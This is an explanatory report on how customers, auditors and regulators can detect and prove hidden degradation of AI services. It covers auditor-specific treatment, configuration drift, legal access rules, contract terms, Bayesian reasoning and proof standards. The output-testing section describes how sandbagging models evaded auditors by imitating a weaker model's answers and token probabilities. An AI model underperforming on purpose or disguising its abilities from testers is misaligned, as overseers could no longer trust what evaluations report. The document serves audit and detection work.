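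Because Anthropic retained prompts and answers for 30 days, ARC Prize would have had to hand over its private questions to run its verified tests. It declined, and some other evaluators withheld their private questions too. A private test is valuable because developers haven't seen it, so the evaluators had to choose between testing the model and protecting the test.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, recommends that EU evaluators have access to models both with and without safeguards, because tests of the public version alone may miss underlying abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Fable 5's safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's capabilities directly, but this is true only for testers without special access. It also concludes that a score without the safeguards would describe a model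 the public can't use, which is a good reason to publish both scores.

### When auditors get a different service from customers

A provider that knows who its auditors are can give them better service. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI provider could similarly recognise an auditor by its account, its network address, its use of a special API or familiar test questions. It could then send the auditor's requests to the full model at high effort, while giving ordinary customers a version that costs less to run.

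The difference can also arise without any intent to deceive. One cause is what Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*, where the weights stay the same but the provider later changes a filter, a system prompt or the routing rules, perhaps only for some users or at certain times of day. An audit that was accurate at the time then no longer describes the service.

The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to buy the service as a customer would, using ordinary accounts on several plans, and to mix test tasks with realistic work. The auditor also sends the same tasks through its official access and compares the results.

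One ordinary account isn't enough if the provider treats only some customers differently. If a practice affects 5 per cent of accounts, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen accounts reveals it is at most

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a service deliberately underperforms on 5 per cent of its accounts, an auditor who tests ten accounts at random has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and needs 59 accounts to reach 95 per cent. Configuration records covering all accounts would take much less work to check, if the auditor can trust them.

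The auditor should also avoid announcing when it will test. Brundage and colleagues' highest level includes unannounced inspections and interviews at short notice. When an audit needs access to valuable or sensitive material, they recommend secure test environments in which the provider can't watch or influence the tests. These environments keep the questions from the provider, but the provider still knows that an audit is under way, so they can't replace tests from ordinary accounts.

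The auditor has to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking a statistical fingerprint of the audited model and comparing it with the deployed model's. If the fingerprints differ, the auditor should first ask for the deployed system prompt and settings and apply them to its own copy. Where the hardware supports it, attestation can give stronger evidence about the weights.

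An auditor needs the provider's logs to find out how the router treated a secret test request, but a provider that reads those logs during the audit could spot the tests. Turning off logging for the auditor's traffic would protect the questions but make that traffic easier to recognise. It is better to test from ordinary accounts first and ask for the logs of those requests afterwards.

Auditors who test a service for deliberate underperformance may break the provider's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, which would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow established practices.

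### Why providers limit access

A thief can run stolen weights without any of the provider's safeguards, so providers have good reason to protect them. Access that doesn't include the weights also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who can examine safety classifiers may learn how to get past them, and a dishonest one could use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack.

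Access may also expose trade secrets, particularly when the same evaluator works for several competitors and may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Logs raise privacy concerns because they can contain other customers' prompts. Supervising an audit also takes time from staff who may be busy with a release.

Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Other industries have dealt with similar problems. For example, they note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

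Some of the technical solutions aren't ready for the largest models. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which protected hardware kept each side's secrets from the other, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in public use.

Providers also have less respectable reasons to restrict access. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper audits could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and lead to legal claims. Security is a strong reason to restrict access to weights and unrestricted models, but a weak reason to withhold the date a default effort setting changed. A customer's privacy is no reason to withhold the routing records of that customer's own requests.

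### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest on access, but mostly for regulators' benefit. Developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outsiders test their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. According to a summary by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2025), exceptions apply if a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or if the developer cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should receive adequate access, which can include token scores, internal values, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access in practice.

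The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and any access the provider's employees have. It can appoint independent experts, who must declare their interests. It can also order a provider to disable logging that would track the Commission's tests. Uuk supports this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

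None of this entitles the firm to see its router logs. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission, so the maker of the coding assistant might have that right. But it would have to allege a breach of the Act, and quietly reducing effort may not count as one. Uuk adds that such companies often depend on the provider they would be accusing, and may fear worse access, higher prices or the end of their service. He wanted the rules to keep complainants' names confidential.

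The United States relies more on disclosure and informal cooperation. A 2023 executive order, which Casper and colleagues cite, required some developers to share test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government still has influence, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

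California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law is designed to settle a customer's complaint about quality. A customer who sues for breach of contract may be able to get internal documents through the court, but this is a slow and expensive way to find out how a service routes requests.

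The latest international commitment is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. That criticism is fair on outside testing, which the signatories promise only "where appropriate" and with no deadline. This gives a company wide discretion to decide against testing.

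### What a customer could put in a contract

Since the law gives customers so little, the firm should try to get records through its contract. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), which covers buying AI and other automated systems, warns that these systems can change in real time and that buyers need expert help to monitor them.

A *fixed-version* clause should cover more than the weights, which Anthropic already says it keeps fixed. The firm should ask the provider to fix the numerical precision, system prompt, default effort and routing rules, or give each combination a version number. The maker of the coding assistant should do the same for its own software.

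The provider will sometimes need to change the service, so the contract should require notice and a period in which both versions are available. Two weeks would be enough for the firm, whose nightly test needs about five nights to detect a fall of 3 percentage points. The provider may have to make urgent security changes first and give notice afterwards.

The firm could ask the provider to report, for every answer, which model produced it, the effort setting actually used, the configuration version, and whether a filter or router intervened. If the provider objects that reporting every filter decision would help attackers, it could instead give those records to an independent auditor, who would tell the firm only whether a restriction explains the failures it observed.

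The provider should keep these records long enough for the firm to notice a problem. If the firm looks into a September change in late November, records kept for 30 days will be gone. The provider could keep the technical details for six months and delete the prompts and answers much sooner, which would reduce the privacy risk.

The contract should also allow the firm to test the service, publish the results, and bring in an auditor if a dispute continues. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, but the provider should be able to review the report only for secrets and factual errors. METR had to rely on an informal understanding that the provider's review would be limited in this way.

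A small firm has little chance of negotiating such terms with a large provider. It can still compare the standard terms of several providers, or buy through a cloud company that offers better ones. Governments and other large customers have more bargaining power, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers make audits a condition of purchase. The most useful concession for a small firm might be an automatic refund whenever the records show a different model or a lower effort setting than it ordered, because the firm wouldn't have to prove why the change happened.

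## Weighing the evidence about cause and intent

Until a customer gets the provider's records, it has to infer the cause from test results that each fit more than one explanation. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. It multiplies the probability of each explanation H by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the new result if H is true, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

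P(H | result) = P(H) × P(result | H) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × P(result | Hⱼ)

### A worked case

A second company, which makes network-monitoring software, has weaker evidence than the firm. Its nightly score has slipped from 160 repairs out of 200 to 152. If 20 programs changed outcome, the loss is 8/√20 = 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. The company therefore starts by giving a 50 per cent probability to no real change or only a capability limit, 25 per cent to a fault, 20 per cent to reduced effort and 5 per cent to a policy restriction.

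It then finds that the fall is confined to security code. A restriction would often produce this pattern, while luck, reduced effort and most faults would not.

Next, the company gets a verified account and runs both accounts on the same nights. The ordinary account still fails the security repairs, while the verified one does them as well as ever. Again, a restriction best predicts the result, though a fault might affect only the servers that ordinary accounts reach, or a verified account might come with a higher effort setting.

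| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of a fall in one topic | After the first finding | Likelihood of full quality on a verified account | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real change, or a capability limit | 50% | 0.05 | 25% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Fault | 25% | 0.10 | 25% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Reduced effort | 20% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.10 | 3% |
| Policy restriction | 5% | 0.80 | 40% | 0.70 | 85% |

For the first finding, the four products are 0.025, 0.025, 0.010 and 0.040, which add up to 0.100. Dividing each product by that total gives the fourth column. A restriction is now the most likely explanation, but its probability is only 40 per cent. The second finding raises that to about 85 per cent.

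The company made up its starting figures, so it should check how much they matter. Together, the two findings are 112 times as likely under a restriction as under the other explanations, using the company's weights for those explanations, so the company multiplies its starting odds of a restriction by 112. A starting probability of 20 per cent becomes 97 per cent, and 1 per cent becomes 53 per cent. Someone who started at one in a thousand would reach only 10 per cent and could reasonably ask for more tests.

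The likelihoods are guesses too. None of the three infrastructure faults that Anthropic described in 2025 was confined to one subject, and neither was the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning. That fits a likelihood of 0.10, but finding no such faults among four would also be unsurprising if the true figure were 0.40.

The table leaves out sandbagging because it would be odd in routine repairs. If the company gave sandbagging a starting probability of 1 per cent and likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.05, its final probability would be below 1 per cent.

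### Findings that overlap

Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that, under each explanation, the first finding doesn't change the chance of the second. That can easily be false. A fault confined to security code may well be in the safety filter, and a verified account may skip that filter. Given the first finding, the chance that a fault would leave the verified account unaffected might then be 0.60 instead of 0.10. With that change, the probability of a restriction falls to 62 per cent and that of a fault rises to 33 per cent.

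Running the accounts at different times causes another kind of overlap. Suppose the company had tested only the verified account and compared it with the ordinary account's earlier bad nights. If those nights were unlucky, almost any new run would look like a recovery. The likelihood of the result under the first explanation might then be 0.80 instead of 0.05, and the probability of a restriction would end at 54 per cent. Running both accounts on the same nights avoids this, because if the earlier results were bad luck, the ordinary account would probably recover too.

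### The limit on all output tests

Better tests can improve on these figures, but only up to a point. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y from an honest service with a weak model, and Q(y) the same probability for a service that restricts a stronger model. Any test comes down to a set A of answers that raise the alarm. Its detection rate is Q(A), its false-alarm rate is P(A), and the difference is

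Q(A) − P(A) = Σ [Q(y) − P(y)], summed over the answers in A

This sum is largest when A contains every answer that the restricted service gives more often than the honest one, and no others. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total excess on those answers equals the total shortfall on the rest, and each is half of the overall gap. Therefore

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ ½ Σ |Q(y) − P(y)|, summed over all answers

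The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Tossing a coin to decide doubtful answers doesn't help, because a randomized test is an average of non-random tests and can't do better than the best of them.

For example, suppose the weak model repairs a security program correctly 56 per cent of the time, gets it wrong 42 per cent and refuses 2 per cent, while the restricted model's figures are 56, 36 and 8. If the tester records only these three outcomes, the distance is 0.06. The best test on one answer is to flag the service if it refuses, which detects 8 per cent of restricted services and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones.

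More answers usually help. Over n independent answers the distance is at most n times as large, so a test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs at least 0.75/0.06 = 12.5, or 13 whole answers, and in practice many more. But y can also stand for a whole investigation with thousands of requests, each chosen based on earlier answers. If the restricted model answers every request exactly as the weaker one would, the two investigations have the same distribution and the distance is zero. Every test then raises the alarm equally often for both services, however many requests the tester sends.

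In practice, a model's imitation of a weaker model is imperfect, but it can be good enough to evade detection. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were harder to detect when the red team trained them on a weaker model's answers than when it trained them to behave as if told to underperform. Matching the weaker model's token probabilities, not just its chosen tokens, also helped the models evade detection.

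The result covers only what the tester can observe from the requests it can send. If the tester also records delays and token counts, the provider has to imitate those too. The tester can get around the limit with a verified account if the restriction doesn't apply to that account, because its answers then come from a different distribution. Fine-tuning that removes the imitation also gets around the limit.

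A provider can also weaken a test by degrading only some requests. Cai and colleagues describe partial substitution as a mixture in which a fraction q of answers comes from a worse source D and the rest from P. The distance between the service and P is then q times the distance between D and P. If the provider degrades 1 per cent of requests, no test on a single answer can have a detection rate more than one percentage point above its false-alarm rate.

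The number of requests a tester needs depends on how easy it is to recognise a degraded answer. If every degraded answer is unmistakable, 161 random requests give an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If degraded answers only fail more often than normal ones, the tester needs far more requests, unless it can choose tasks that the provider is likely to degrade, as it can when the restriction covers a narrow range of tasks.

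### Why intent needs other evidence

Two providers could lower the effort setting by the same amount, one to save money and the other because its tests wrongly showed no harm. Their answers would have the same distribution, so no output test could distinguish the two reasons.

The second company's 85 per cent is therefore only the probability that there is a restriction. The provider may not have meant it to affect ordinary repairs. If the company thinks that, given a restriction, there is a 60 per cent chance the provider did mean it to affect them, the probability that the provider deliberately withheld help is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51 per cent.

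Evidence of intent has to come from the circumstances of a change, because harm alone doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Anthropic deliberately told Claude Code to be brief and later found that the instruction had unintentionally lowered scores. An apparent bug in OpenAI's checks for cyber abuse moved ordinary users to an older model, which could look targeted.

*Timing* is the easiest evidence to find and often the weakest. In April 2026, users suspected that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to cut costs or free computation for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the lower default effort in Claude Code but denied that computing constraints or Mythos had anything to do with it. Large AI companies announce launches so often that almost any change will fall close to one. Timing is stronger evidence if, over many cycles,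 quality drops when the service is busy and recovers when it isn't.

*Who benefits* is ambiguous too, because lower effort saves the provider money whatever the reason for it. Another clue is whether users could undo the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could raise the effort again, but people paying for the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic product, or of the Claude desktop app could not change the default at the time. A provider that only wanted faster replies would have little reason to withhold the option, though it may not have built that option yet.

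*Disclosure* matters most when a provider departs from its own habits. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose changes to a model after its release, and the average was 16.4 out of 37 points. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of the versions behind their aliases. None let an outsider trace an answer back to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. Silence this common is weak evidence of concealment, and a false denial would be much stronger evidence. In the Claude Code case, the evidence points away from concealment, because the product's head, Boris Cherny, posted on X two days after the change to explain how users could adjust the setting.

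*Internal records* can settle the question if they show what staff knew and wanted when they decided. A message in which someone sets a savings target and asks colleagues not to mention the change would be hard to explain as innocent. Test results that showed staff no loss of quality would support the explanation that they made an honest mistake.

*Conduct after discovery* matters because a provider that leaves a change in place after learning that it does harm has chosen to do so, whatever its original reason for the change. A quick reversal is harder to interpret, because an honest company and one that has been caught would both want to reverse the change. Refunds are also an uncertain guide to intent. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic refunded nobody for the weeks when Claude Code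 was degraded, although it reset usage limits and later raised them. If true, this is relevant to what customers lost, but barely to why the faults occurred.

### How much proof is enough

The right standard depends on the harm that a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, c the harm of making it wrongly, and b the harm of staying silent when it is true. Speaking up has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)c is less than pb, or

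p > c / (b + c)

A *support complaint* needs very little evidence. If a needless complaint wastes an hour of everyone's time and an unreported problem would waste 19 hours, a 5 per cent chance of a problem is enough to justify complaining. The company should send the failed requests with their times and settings, and it doesn't need a theory of the cause. Accusing the provider of bad faith at this stage would only slow the exchange.

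A *contract claim* in an ordinary civil case usually has to be more likely true than not, a standard that treats the two kinds of error as about equally bad. The customer generally doesn't need to prove intent, since a provider that breaks a promise by accident has still broken it. But the customer must identify a promise. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that providers change and retire models at their own discretion, with zero to six months' notice, and state these notice periods in documentation they can edit. A court would also want the company's test results and an expert to explain them. It would have little use for the 85 per cent, because that depends on the company's own starting figures.

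American courts have begun to hear such disputes. The case closest to the firm's complaint is a proposed class action filed in June against the AI search company Perplexity. The plaintiffs accuse the company of rerouting queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*, 2026). They also say the service shrank partway through fixed terms they had already agreed to (Konnath, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, 2026).

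A lawsuit about the quantity of usage has got further. Anthropic advertised its two Claude Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. That was true of each five-hour session, but weekly limits also applied, and the plaintiffs calculated that for one model the plans gave only 3.5 and 6 times as much per week. The judge held in an order of 6 November 2026 (Justia, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*) that people who pay monthly could plausibly read the promise as a monthly one. A court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so he has not found that Anthropic misled anyone.

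The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation survived, and neither generally requires an intent to deceive. Two other parts of the ruling are less encouraging for business customers. The judge dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under a consumer statute, with leave to amend, because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal purposes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that the judge also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by lowering the limits partway through a month that customers had paid for. A customer who was promised something specific, such as a named model at a stated effort level, therefore seems to have a stronger case than one who says only that the service got worse.

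European consumers have more help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), a trader that supplies a digital service over time may change it beyond what is needed to meet the contract's standards only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, among other conditions. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Burden of proof* (2019) reproduces the rule that, if a defect appears within a year, the trader must prove that the service conformed to the contract when it was supplied. For a continuing subscription, the trader bears this burden for as long as the supply lasts. This suits AI services well because the provider has the logs.

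Providers may try to remove some of this protection through their standard terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) points out that EU law lists a term as potentially unfair if it limits consumers' rights when a service performs inadequately. None of these rules covers the firm or the second company, because both buy as businesses.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) goes further than contract law, arguing that agreeing to use an assistant in one configuration cannot count as consent to another that the developer introduces on its own. The argument is strongest for companion services, where people form attachments. For a coding assistant, notice and a chance to cancel would probably be enough.

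A *published accusation* should meet a higher standard, because it can damage a reputation and later corrections rarely reach every reader. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as silence about a true one, publishing requires at least a 90 per cent probability that the accusation is true. The second company's evidence falls short of this for a restriction, and far short for a deliberate attempt to withhold help. The company could still publish what it can prove, such as the finding that ordinary accounts do worse than verified ones on its security tasks, along with the data and any reply from the provider. It should check its contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

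A regulator's finding can lead to large fines, and a regulator can demand internal records, so it has little excuse for relying on output tests alone. Intent may affect the penalty more than it affects whether the regulator finds an infringement. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for negligent infringements as well as intentional ones.

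Identifying a rule that the provider broke may be the harder task. Abraham and Bucknall note that current frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining when a provider must disclose one. They propose three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, and a change to a component such as a filter. A regulator could establish any of these without proving a motive.

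A regulator also has to tie its finding to a date. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts the results for up to a year. Facchini tested how models from five providers chose between start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, in three rounds over 13 months. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the bias was about four-fifths as large as before. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating the audit whenever the provider changes the model.
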